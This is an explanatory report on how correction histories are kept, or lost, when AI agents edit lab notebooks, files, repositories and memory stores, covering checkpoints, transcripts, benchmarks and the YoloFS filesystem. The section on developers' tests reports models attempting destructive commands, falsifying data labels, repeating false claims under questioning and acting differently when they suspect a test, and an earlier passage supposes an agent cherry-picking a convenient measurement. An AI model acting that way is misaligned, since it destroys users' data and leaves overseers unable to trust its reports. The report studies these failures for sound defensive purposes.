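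The trail can also leave it unclear who made a change. An agent that ran experiments shared one account with a separate program that wrote notebook entries from the agent's session logs. Other writes by agents were recorded under Penkov's own account. The interface mark separates agents' writes from manual ones, but the account does not always show which agent made them.

### Two hardness values for one test

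Nanoindentation presses a tiny tip into a material's surface to find its hardness and its modulus, a measure of stiffness. For one such test, the notebook contained two pairs of these values, with nothing to show which pair was current.

Somebody had typed the first pair of numbers before uploading the instrument's files. Those numbers didn't match the values that the notebook's file-reading plug-in extracted from the files, but the second pair did.

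The notebook kept both pairs but had no mark showing how they were related. On paper, a single line through the first pair would have shown that the second replaced it, and electronic notebooks designed to supersede entries record the same link. Timestamps aren't enough, because a later entry may add to an earlier one rather than replace it. Hardness depends on which indents the analyst includes, so the two pairs could have been two readings of the same test. The second pair seems more likely to be the right one because it matches the files, but a reader has to compare them to find that out.

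In another study, somebody had entered a hardness of 14.1 GPa and a modulus of 1,170 GPa. When Penkov and Shen ran the reader on the stored file, it returned 8.97 and 1,330 GPa. Perhaps somebody had changed the file, or a newer reader calculated differently, or the analyst had chosen different indents. Nobody could tell from the database which had happened, because it did not record the reader's version and 62 per cent of its files had no hash.

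Penkov and Shen traced 26 values that people had entered in six studies. Thirteen matched the reader's output, four differed from it, and nine had no extracted number to compare. In the two studies that agents had recorded, the agents named a source file for every number they reported, but only in free text. They entered no results in the notebook's table of values, so a person could follow the references but a database query could not.

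### Source records and the drift check

Penkov and Shen then redesigned the notebook to attach a source record to each value. For a number from an instrument file, the record identifies the file, the reader and its version, and the extracted quantity. If the number depends on a choice, such as which indents to include, the record can store that too. A value typed by hand gets the label "Manual".

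An automated drift check reruns the reader on the stored file and flags the value if the number, the reader or the reader's version has changed, or if the file is missing. If the notebook attributes a hardness of 14.1 GPa to a file that gives 8.97, the check will find the mismatch.

Checking a recorded number against its source file will not recover an earlier entry. Suppose somebody extracts the number from the file again and replaces 14.1 with 8.97. The new value passes the check, but a reader who wants to know why an older report used 14.1 will find no record of the earlier entry. The check tests only whether the current number is right, so a paper page with the old entry hidden under correction fluid could also pass.

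The redesign preserves some old numbers indirectly. When somebody edits a value that came from a file, the notebook changes its label to "Manual" and notes the earliest reader. If the file and that version of the reader still exist, somebody could probably extract the original number again. A calculated value also stores a copy of each input as it was when the calculation ran. If somebody later overwrites the area of a wear track, the old area remains in the source record of any wear rate calculated from it, and the drift check flags the difference. A typed weight never used in such a calculation has neither protection.

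The check is also weak against selective reporting. In one test of a coating's thickness, different choices of reference area gave heights from 230 to 770 nanometres. An agent could try several areas and keep the most convenient height, and the check would reproduce that height exactly. At most, it would flag that the choice differed from the file's saved default. The rejected heights are like Ava's trial injections, except that the notebook would not contain them.

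Agents recorded 46 values in two short trials of the redesigned notebook, and the drift check found no changes. A separate script closely reproduced 44 of the values from the raw files. The trials tested whether new values kept their sources, but did not test what happens when somebody replaces a value. Penkov and Shen have not yet measured how often the check flags a value in routine use.

All of this evidence comes from one laboratory, where Penkov uses the notebook. He also designed it and owns the company that develops it. The notebook was still under development during the audit, so some gaps may reflect older software rather than how people worked. However, he and Shen set their rules for choosing studies before looking at the records, and they published the data behind their counts.

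### What six platforms keep

Penkov and Shen also compared APS ELN with five other research platforms.

| Platform | Link from a number to its file | Earlier numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| eLabFTW 6.0.6 | None | Log of the new value only |
| openBIS 20.10.13.1 | To a dataset, which may hold several files | Changes to each property |
| RSpace 2.27.0 | None | A revision at each save |
| NOMAD 1.4.3 | To an upload entry | None |
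| Chemotion ELN 3.1.3 | None | Full revisions |
| APS ELN 2.2 | To the file, for each value | None |

Chemotion would let a reader see both 10.42 and 10.24, but would not link either number to a file. APS ELN would link 10.24 to a file but lose 10.42. openBIS comes closest to keeping both numbers and the link to a file. In eLabFTW, a reader might recover an old number from the log entry for the previous change, if the log goes back far enough.

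The comparison relied on documentation and source code, not on running installations, so it may have missed features. Penkov's commercial interest matters less for the last column, where no product does worse than his own. The table does not show whether a platform prompts users for a reason when they change something, so even one that keeps full revisions may not meet the standard for a no-erasure correction.

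### What a coding tool's checkpoint covers

Several coding tools save snapshots, called checkpoints, that let the user undo an agent's changes. Claude Code makes one before each user prompt. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, the feature tracks only changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so it misses those made through shell commands such as `sed -i`, which replaces text inside a file. The old table may survive in a checkpoint if the agent corrects 10.42 with the editing tool, but no checkpoint records a correction made with `sed -i`.

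Checkpoints can also miss a value that an agent enters and then corrects while working on a single prompt. If the agent enters 10.42 and changes it to 10.24, the checkpoint from before the prompt contains neither number, and the next one can contain only 10.24. Anthropic says checkpoints usually omit edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, and recommends Git for permanent history.

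Other tools cover more, though often only if the user turns the feature on. Google's *Checkpointing* describes how Gemini CLI saves all the project's files to a separate Git repository before an approved tool modifies any of them. Each snapshot should therefore include any changes that shell commands had already made to those files. Gemini CLI stores the conversation and the pending tool call with the snapshot. The feature is off by default. Hermes Agent can also take a snapshot before destructive shell commands. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says this is also off by default, because most users never roll anything back and the stored copies take up a lot of space.

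| Tool | When it takes a snapshot | Changes by shell commands | How long the snapshot lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each prompt | Not tracked | The latest 100 in a session, until about 30 days after the session last saved one |
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved file change, if switched on | Included in the next snapshot | No stated limit |
| Copilot CLI | At each prompt, in a Git repository with at least one commit | Reversed on rewinding | Deleted if the user rewinds past it |
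| Cursor | As the agent changes files | No statement | Until automatic clean-up, or until the user deletes the chat |

The entry for Cursor is based on the company's 2025 documentation and a reply in the forum thread *Checkpoint storage question*. Another thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, confirms that Cursor deliberately offers no restore button for agents that run in the cloud or in the background, which are the agents a user is least likely to be watching.

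OpenAI's documentation for Codex once listed an experimental setting that took a snapshot at each turn so that the user could undo that turn. A change titled *chore: drop undo from the docs*, preserved in a copy of the Codex repository, removed the setting from the documentation. The change does not show whether OpenAI also removed the feature.

Undoing a mistake can destroy evidence. GitHub warns that rewinding to a snapshot in Copilot CLI permanently removes all later snapshots and the session history after that point. Rewinding also deletes files created since the snapshot, whether or not Git tracks them, and reverses the user's own edits. A user who rewinds because an agent entered the wrong weight loses the wrong entry and the conversation about it.

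Claude Code lets the user restore the files and keep the conversation. This option is better for evidence because the user can still read how the error arose. Other researchers have tested whether rollback restores files correctly.

### How long transcripts last

A transcript can fill some of the gaps in the checkpoints. Claude Code's transcripts contain whatever passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. If the agent displayed the table before changing it with `sed -i`, the transcript contains the earlier value, 10.42.

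Claude Code's transcript can also preserve the text from before compaction. Anthropic states that when a user has Claude Code summarise part of a conversation, the original messages stay in the transcript. Anthropic compares this command to ordinary compaction, so ordinary compaction probably leaves the transcript intact too.

By default, however, Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days. Willison (2025), who had 379 MB of transcripts, called this a "nasty default behavior" and changed the setting to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. Recent versions normally keep a transcript indefinitely if the user started or last continued the session in Anthropic's desktop app.

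The same clean-up deletes the session's scratchpad, a folder where the agent puts intermediate results, helper scripts and drafts. The computer may clear this folder sooner, for instance when it restarts. In the error-rate example, the agent's first script might well have been there. The clean-up leaves Claude Code's memory files in place, but an agent can still rewrite them.

Git also sets a default 30-day limit on the reflog entry of an amended commit. The checkpoint, the transcript and the reflog entry fail in different ways, but they can all become due for deletion at about the same time, which limits their use as backups for one another. Someone who questions the 9.1 per cent figure six weeks later may find that none of them remains. By comparison, the AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

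Claude Code stores transcripts unencrypted, and they can contain passwords that the agent read from a file. Anthropic therefore suggests a shorter retention period to reduce the exposure, and users can also stop the tool from writing transcripts. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex keeps a local history file only if the user has history persistence enabled. A laboratory could preserve the record and protect the passwords by moving transcripts of sessions that involved its data to a store with restricted access.

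Session transcripts should be moved in full, not replaced with summaries. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that linked readable session logs to the corresponding development tasks. AI-written summaries of the logs abbreviated or obscured the agent's decisions. The paper suggests instructing the agent to preserve critical decisions and prompts, which may help, but the agent would still choose what counts as critical.

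### Rewritten history in public repositories

Checkpoints and transcripts mostly stay on one machine, but a pull request (a proposed change that others review before merging) leaves a public record. Sun, Randrianaina and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Revisions of Pull Requests with Altered History*, examined 935,011 pull requests on GitHub from February to July 2025. Of these, 242,624, or 26 per cent, had at least one force-push.

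In about 17 per cent of the 568,218 force pushes, the developer only moved the work onto a newer version of the project, without altering the proposed change.

The replaced commits also survived more often than they would on a plain Git server. Sun and colleagues could retrieve and compare the commits from before and after the push in 78.5 per cent of cases. Deleted commits or branches caused nearly all the failures. GitHub's pull request page also records each force push and links to both commits, so a reviewer can see that commits were replaced.

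Squash-merging combines all the commits in a pull request into one when a project accepts it, which leaves less in the main history. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Ground Is Shifting*, found signs of it in 39 per cent of large public projects in 2025, up from 18 per cent in 2016. In eight well-known projects that use it, between 35 and 65 per cent of merged pull requests had more than one commit to combine. If an agent follows a no-erasure rule and corrects a wrong result in a second commit, a squash merge can still remove the wrong version from the main history. GitHub may still list both commits on the pull request's page, but a fresh clone of the main branch has only the combined one.

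*Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) reconstructs 166.7 million force pushes in 19.9 million repositories, from records that go back to at least 2012. These figures do not separate agents from people, but rewriting was common long before coding agents.

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Those with a force push during review were less likely to be merged. They suggest that rewriting disrupts the reviewers' understanding of the change, but their data cannot show that it caused the rejections, because a pull request that already has problems may need more rewriting. They do not report how often agents force-pushed, though their dataset records it for each pull request.

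Commit counts are a poor substitute for a record of corrections. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had fewer commits than people's, and that this was the largest difference between the two groups. But an agent with one commit may have got the work right the first time, corrected it five times before committing, or amended the same commit five times.

Researchers also have to recognise an agent's commits before they can count them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that agents usually commit through the shell and may or may not be named as author or co-author. Public data also omit whatever an agent amended away before its first push, as in the error-rate example. To count such corrections, researchers would need to collect reflogs or session transcripts from developers' own machines before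 those records expired.

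## Controlled tests of agents editing files, documents and notes

Public repositories do not show what an agent corrected before its first push. In a controlled test, researchers keep a copy of the original and compare it with what the model returns, so they can also find changes nobody asked for. A no-erasure rule is hard to apply to such changes, because nobody records a reason for a change they don't know about.

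### Edits that should cancel out

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. To avoid marking the results by hand, they paired each instruction with a second one that undoes it. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage.

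The model carries out each instruction in a new session and has no original ledger to copy from when it merges the files. A model that left the document alone both times would get a perfect score, so the researchers also checked that the models attempted the edits.

Each field has its own comparison program. The one for recipes bases 40 per cent of the score on ingredients, 40 per cent on steps and 20 per cent on tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing it as 0.2 kg has no effect. General-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, were poor at telling such changes apart.

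Each test consisted of ten pairs of edits, 20 in total. The documents were a few thousand tokens long (a token averages about three-quarters of an English word). The scores below are out of 100. A large failure is a drop of at least ten points over a single pair of edits.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
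| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The best three models lost about 25 per cent of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50 per cent. A short trial would not have predicted these results, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

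The damage also depended on the kind of document. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but models did worse on prose and on specialised formats such as earnings statements. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. Good performance on a laboratory's analysis scripts is therefore little reason to trust an agent with its written reports.

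### Why a spot check can miss the damage

The models often returned a document nearly intact several times and then damaged it badly in one round. Large failures accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. With GPT 5.4, 13.9 per cent of runs had a large failure in the first pair of edits, and 55.2 per cent had one by the tenth pair. Of the runs without a large failure in the first pair, 48 per cent had one later, which a reviewer who checked only the first pair would have missed.

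Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. A deleted ledger line may show up as a shorter file, but an altered amount looks like any other amount, as 10.42 did in the analyst's notebook.

An agent's description of its work would probably include the edit that the user requested and omit the accidental damage. A program that compares the file before and after each edit would show both. A laboratory should therefore make correction records from stored copies and use the agent's description only to record the reason for each correction. If the laboratory also keeps the version from before the first edit, it can undo all of the damage that Laban and colleagues measured.

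The models in the main experiment returned each edited document as text, without tools. An agent with tools could in principle change only the relevant lines. Laban and colleagues tested this by giving four GPT models a simple harness that let them read and write files and run code. All four did worse than they had without tools, by six points on average, and GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models often wrote out file contents directly instead of using code. GPT 4.1 relied on code for 10 per cent of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45 per cent.

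This result may not hold for commercial coding agents, which have more sophisticated harnesses. The tasks were also harder than most corrections. Splitting, merging and classifying caused the most damage, while small changes to text caused less. Replacing one mistyped weight is probably safer than the scores suggest, provided the agent does not rewrite the whole file.

Damage also increased with file size. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Its score kept falling with more edits, and was below 60 on the ordinary documents after 100.

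All 19 models in the experiment date from March 2026 or earlier, and models have improved quickly. GPT 5.4 scored nearly five times as high as the version of GPT 4o in the table, which came out 16 months earlier. Later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may well do better.

### Notes that shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122

An agent that rewrites its notes after every task takes a similar risk. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) followed one notes file through a series of tasks in AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, such as email and file storage. The agent used an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrites the whole file at each step.

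At step 60 the agent's notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, lower than the 63.7 per cent the same agent scored without any notes.

This was a single case, and it does not show how often such a collapse happens. Zhang and colleagues then designed a method, ACE, in which no model rewrites the whole file. It works as follows:

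1. The agent attempts a task with the notes available and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. In a separate step, the model reviews the attempt and its outcome and draws lessons from them, refining the lessons over as many as five rounds.
3. The model turns the lessons into a small set of new entries, without writing out the old ones.
4. An ordinary program adds the new entries to the file. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful.
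5. From time to time, or when the notes become too long, the program removes entries that closely resemble others and prunes those of little use.

In the main AppWorld comparison, the agent completed 63.7 per cent of ordinary tasks without notes and 76.2 per cent with ACE. When the researchers removed ACE's itemised updates, it completed 67.3 per cent. Adding entries separately therefore accounted for 8.9 of the 12.5 points gained. This comparison is stronger evidence than the collapse of one file, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

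ACE protects notes from careless summarising, but it does not keep a no-erasure record, because it updates some entries in place and removes others. In the error-rate example, ACE might treat the notes on the agent's two matching methods as near-duplicates and remove one, which would hide that the agent had a choice.

Such a loss may not show in the agent's performance. On a test of labelling terms in financial documents, ACE scored 78.6 per cent when it pruned the notes at 10,000 tokens and 78.3 per cent when it let them grow to 100,000. The agent apparently did not need the extra text, but a reviewer might need it to find out why the agent rejected a method.

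Merging can also harm performance. An early version of the memory system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) merged similar facts as it stored them. It scored 0.62 on questions about a project and 0.13 on recalling dialogue, and did worse on unchanging facts than an ordinary search of stored text. The final version keeps distinct facts separate. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' stored memory, that condensed notes can lose an exact date or identifier and still score well on general recall.

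Compaction could also remove a user's instructions, such as "never overwrite raw data", but Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of the agent's lessons, not of instructions. The evidence for instructions is still the 28 user reports in which an instruction dropped out of the conversation, and those reports do not show how often compaction was the cause.

### Updating a memory entry or marking it invalid

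Some agents store what they learn as separate entries in a database. When a fact changes, the database can replace the old entry or keep it with a mark. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) describes both designs. In Mem0, a language model issues commands to update or delete entries. Zep keeps an outdated fact but marks it invalid, with a timestamp. Mem0 also has a graph-based version that marks entries invalid, so a laboratory can't tell from the product's name alone whether old entries survive.

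*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) explains how a database can keep multiple versions of a fact. The database stores two periods for each version. Valid time is when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time is when the database held that version as current.

Suppose an agent stores an error rate of 12.4 per cent on Monday and corrects it to 9.1 per cent on Tuesday. The database ends the first version's transaction time and adds a second version. If the owner gave a customer the figure on Monday, a reader can later look up what the database held that day and find 12.4 per cent. Deleting an entry ends both of its time periods but leaves the entry in the database.

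The two periods can also distinguish a correction from a change in the world. A customer's old address was right until they moved, but a mistyped address was never right. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that labels each replaced version either "superseded" or "contradicted", which could make this distinction easier to read.

*LEDGER* (2026) adds the condition that a new value replaces the current one only if its source is at least as trusted as the current value's source. If a laboratory trusted balance printouts more than an agent's estimates, the agent could not replace a printed weight with an estimate.

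Unlike an overwritten notes file, these designs keep the old value and the date of the change. But timestamps and labels do not give the reason for a correction or identify the person responsible. Engram, the system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), links each fact to the conversation or event it came from, so a reader could look there for the reason, if anyone stated it.

Keeping old entries does not ensure that an agent gives the current answer. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a 2025 test of questions about updated facts, on which Mem0 scored 18.0 and Zep 7.0. Those low scores may be due more to how each system extracts and finds facts than to what it deletes. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment in which a system that maintained its own limited memory fell from 68 to 28 per cent accuracy on updated facts as the conversations became 24 times longer. Repeated updating is evidently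 hard for both kinds of system.

### Whether old entries mislead the agent

The main objection to keeping wrong entries is that the agent may read them again and act on them. A person sees at once that a number has been crossed out, but a model receives text, in which the old number can be as prominent as the new one. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override newer evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher and because nothing marks it as out of date.

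*Ground Truth First* offers some support for the objection. The model gave 72 correct answers out of 81 when its memory presented facts as separate dated versions, including superseded ones, and 79 when its memory described the history in prose. The paper attributes the difference to the old values that the first memory showed the model.

However, the better memory also kept its history. A sentence such as "The error rate is 9.1 per cent, corrected from 12.4 after removing duplicates" contains the old number but leaves little doubt about which is current. The result therefore supports explaining a correction next to the current value, but doesn't show that an agent does better when nobody keeps the old value. The difference was also only seven questions, from one test.

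Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of bad entries directly. On the financial labelling task, they told the part of ACE that draws lessons to produce harmful ones at set intervals.

| Notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No notes | 70.7% |
| ACE, harmful lessons at every step | 66.7% |
| ACE, harmful lessons at every fifth step | 76.1% |
| ACE, harmful lessons at every tenth step | 77.0% |
| ACE, no deliberately harmful lessons | 78.3% |

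Occasional bad lessons lowered the agent's score by about two points at most, but with a constant supply of them the agent did worse than with no notes. The errors in this test were not labelled, so entries marked as wrong might do less harm. But ACE can filter out entries that the agent has found harmful, and the agent's tolerance for bad lessons may depend partly on this kind of removal, which a no-erasure rule would forbid.

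Notes can also do harm when nobody has sabotaged them, because an agent without reliable feedback may store its mistakes as lessons. When ACE updated its notes during the same financial task without access to correct answers, its accuracy was 67.3 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent with no notes. Dynamic Cheatsheet's accuracy fell to 68.3 per cent.

Even accurate text can worsen a model's performance. Laban and colleagues normally gave the models 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the task did not require. When they left these out, GPT 5.4's score after 20 edits rose from 71.5 to 77.8. An agent that reads every superseded entry before every task would probably perform worse for a similar reason, however clearly the entries were marked.

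### Storing old entries without loading them

An agent does not have to read everything its database keeps. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* describes a system that records when each fact starts and stops being valid, with a pointer to whatever replaced it. An ordinary query returns only facts that are still valid. According to the paper, the system matched ordinary text search on facts that did not change and clearly beat it on facts that did.

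That supports the claim that an agent can work well while its old entries stay in storage. It does not show that a reviewer can retrieve those entries, because the paper did not test questions about earlier dates. Engram also filters facts by date and gives the model a short selection. Its paper argues that this selection works better than the full history. In both cases, the evidence comes from the people who built the system.

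*LEDGER* separates two errors that a test of a memory system should cover: returning an old value as the current one, and returning a later value when asked about an earlier time. A database that overwrites its entries can avoid the first error but not the second, because it no longer holds the earlier value, such as Monday's error rate.

The filter works only if the system detects that one fact replaces another. If it stores 9.1 per cent as a separate fact and leaves 12.4 per cent marked as valid, a search may return both. The hardness test in APS ELN had the same fault, with two pairs of values and no mark showing which was current.

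Hiding every rejected entry could also lead an agent to repeat a mistake. If a later agent sees only "9.1 per cent", it may count the duplicates again when new records arrive. Its working notes should keep the lesson, such as "remove duplicates before counting", with a link to the stored correction. The agent needs the old figure and the deleted script only when somebody questions the result.

Marking an entry invalid is not enough when data must be removed entirely, such as a patient's name entered by mistake. In *LEDGER*'s tests, the set-up for Mem0 deleted entries only by event identifier. When a request only described what to forget, the delete command removed nothing, although Mem0 could still act on the request through an ordinary update. *LEDGER* notes that another integration might behave differently.

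### Developers' tests of destructive actions

Developers also test whether their agents destroy users' data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, says the company's earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. It says a simple request such as "reset the branch" can lead to dangerous commands, including `git reset --hard` and forced pushes.

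OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it did not revert them. It also added instructions to the harness so that the model would clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing. A new test then measured whether the model preserved the user's changes. This training protects the user's work but not necessarily the agent's own earlier results, as in the error-rate example, where the agent wrote both the old figure and the new one.

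OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more recent scores from tests in simulated workplace software for tasks such as email, project management and sales. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, but each task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a policy on when the model should stop and ask for approval.

| Model | Destructive actions, without the policy | Destructive actions, with the policy | All harmful outcomes, with the policy |
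|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The last column includes other harms, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks. The figures come from the card's original table of 3 September. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, so later results may not be comparable.

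An agent that scores 0.0 per cent in simulated office software may still delete research data. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the results of most tool calls. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals don't show how often either model deleted anything, because serious misbehaviour includes uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service as well as deleting cloud data without approval.

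The models may also have behaved differently because they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The card also covers false reports, which matter more for correction records. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, GPT-6 Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. Its rate of 0.17 per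 cent is low, but a laboratory that relied on the agent's own reports could not identify the falsified runs.

An agent can avoid destructive actions and still leave no record of a correction. For example, it could ask the owner's permission, replace 12.4 with 9.1 in the result file and touch nothing else. It would pass a test for data destruction, but the next reader would find only 9.1. To test corrections, a developer could plant a wrong value in a file, ask the agent to fix it, and check whether a second person can find the old value, the reason for the change, the date and who was responsible.

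## Experiments on undoing what an agent changed

A user can reverse an agent's change only if the old content still exists somewhere. Making every change reversible therefore seems like a simple way to protect earlier entries. Two teams tested versions of this idea in 2026. One built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The other sorted agents' tools by whether anyone can undo their effects, then tested some of the undo procedures.

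### How YoloFS holds changes back

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent and the user's real files. Every command the agent runs goes through YoloFS, including the shell commands that Claude Code's checkpoints miss. The agent sees its usual folders, but YoloFS diverts whatever the agent writes.

Suppose a table contains the mistyped weight 10.42 and an agent has to correct it to 10.24.

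1. The agent runs a command that edits the table. YoloFS copies the table into a separate store and lets the command change the copy. The real file still contains 10.42.
2. YoloFS adds a line to its journal, an append-only file. The line gives the table's path, the number of the new copy, and the path's previous backing, meaning where its content came from before the change. Here the previous backing is the real file.
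3. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. It then shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. The agent runs another command, which damages the table. YoloFS makes a second copy for the new changes and leaves the first copy as it was at the snapshot.
5. The agent sees the damage in the summary and returns to the snapshot. YoloFS adds a marker for the return and goes back to using the first copy. The damaged copy and its journal lines remain, so the user can inspect them.
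6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes. The user can commit them, which puts the new table in place of the real one, abort the session, or leave the changes for later. A commit in this sense does not create a Git commit.

When a user restores a snapshot, older snapshot filesystems such as ZFS discard all changes made after it. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, a web page about an earlier version of the system, this erases the evidence of the mistake. Keeping the abandoned changes also lets the agent return to them if restoring the snapshot turns out to be the mistake.

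The agent cannot commit or abort its own changes, and it can reach the real files only through YoloFS. It also cannot delete the journal, whereas an agent working under Git can delete the reflog. This is close to what the MHRA expects of an audit trail, except that the user, who may have a direct interest in the data, still controls the journal.

YoloFS can miss a correction that happens within a single command. Once it has copied a file, further writes before the next snapshot change that copy directly and add nothing to the journal. If a script writes 10.42 and then corrects it to 10.24 in place before finishing, only 10.24 remains. Git has the same gap between commits, but under YoloFS the gap normally lasts only one command.

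Undo does not help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS can pause a command before it opens a sensitive file and ask the user whether to proceed. The journal records the answer.

### Eleven commands that did hidden damage

The researchers wrote 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did damage. In one, a formatting tool deleted documentation, and in another, a data migration emptied the data files. Some of the commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose source code the agent did not have. The researchers ran Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) with and without YoloFS and did not tell it to look for damage.

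Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes in the other three. The real files stayed intact in all 11 because the user had not yet committed anything.

In one of the eight successes, a tool for checking code style deleted two files. The agent remarked that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored the previous snapshot. But when an installation script replaced two settings files with default values, the agent judged this "safe and expected for a dependency installation".

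The agent undid the damage in eight tasks, and in all of them the command had deleted or emptied files. In the two tasks where the command only overwrote files, the agent accepted the new contents. Two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a wrong weight in a results table would be this harder kind of damage, because the table would still be there with a plausible number in it.

The user would then have to catch the error at the final review. A program stood in for the user, so the tests do not measure how often a person would reject the three changes that the agent accepted. The researchers also kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines to make unexpected effects easier for the agent to find. Both agents and people would find a summary of several hundred changed files harder to check.

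### Fewer prompts on routine tasks

The researchers also gave the agents 112 simple tasks, such as copying a file or deleting a folder, to see whether YoloFS got in the way.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Times the user had to act, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS did not prompt the user about files inside the project folder, because the user could still reject changes to them later. The program that simulated the user chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so the table counts a repeated prompt only once.

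An agent can prompt the user less often without reducing oversight. At the end of a YoloFS session, the user reviews a list of the changed files before accepting any of them. A request to approve a command does not provide this list. For a laboratory, the review is therefore a better time to ask for a reason, because the person can see the change that needs explaining.

### Five classes of reversibility

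In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore published a scheme that starts with the tool the agent is about to use and puts each tool call in one of five classes.

| Class | What anyone can recover | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing, so there is nothing to recover | The agent may act |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | The agent may act, then notify the user |
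| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | The agent asks, or stays within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | The earlier state, but only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent asks every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing that would recall the effect or make up for it | The agent never acts alone |

A call belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, there is an existing ability to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit trail that stores old values meets the first condition but may not meet the other two. Emailing a customer the wrong error rate is R4 even if the sender can delete the message, because the customer may have read it.

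A call's class can depend on its arguments as well as the tool. A database tool might only read a table in one call and overwrite it in the next. If no rule covers a call, the scheme classifies it by the tool's broadest effect, and it classifies calls to unknown tools as irreversible. A laboratory can move a call into R1 by saving the old content beforehand, but only if the system confirms that it made the copy.

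Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They classed 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they classed 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. These are draft judgments made with AI assistance, and nobody measured how often the tools' effects were actually irreversible.

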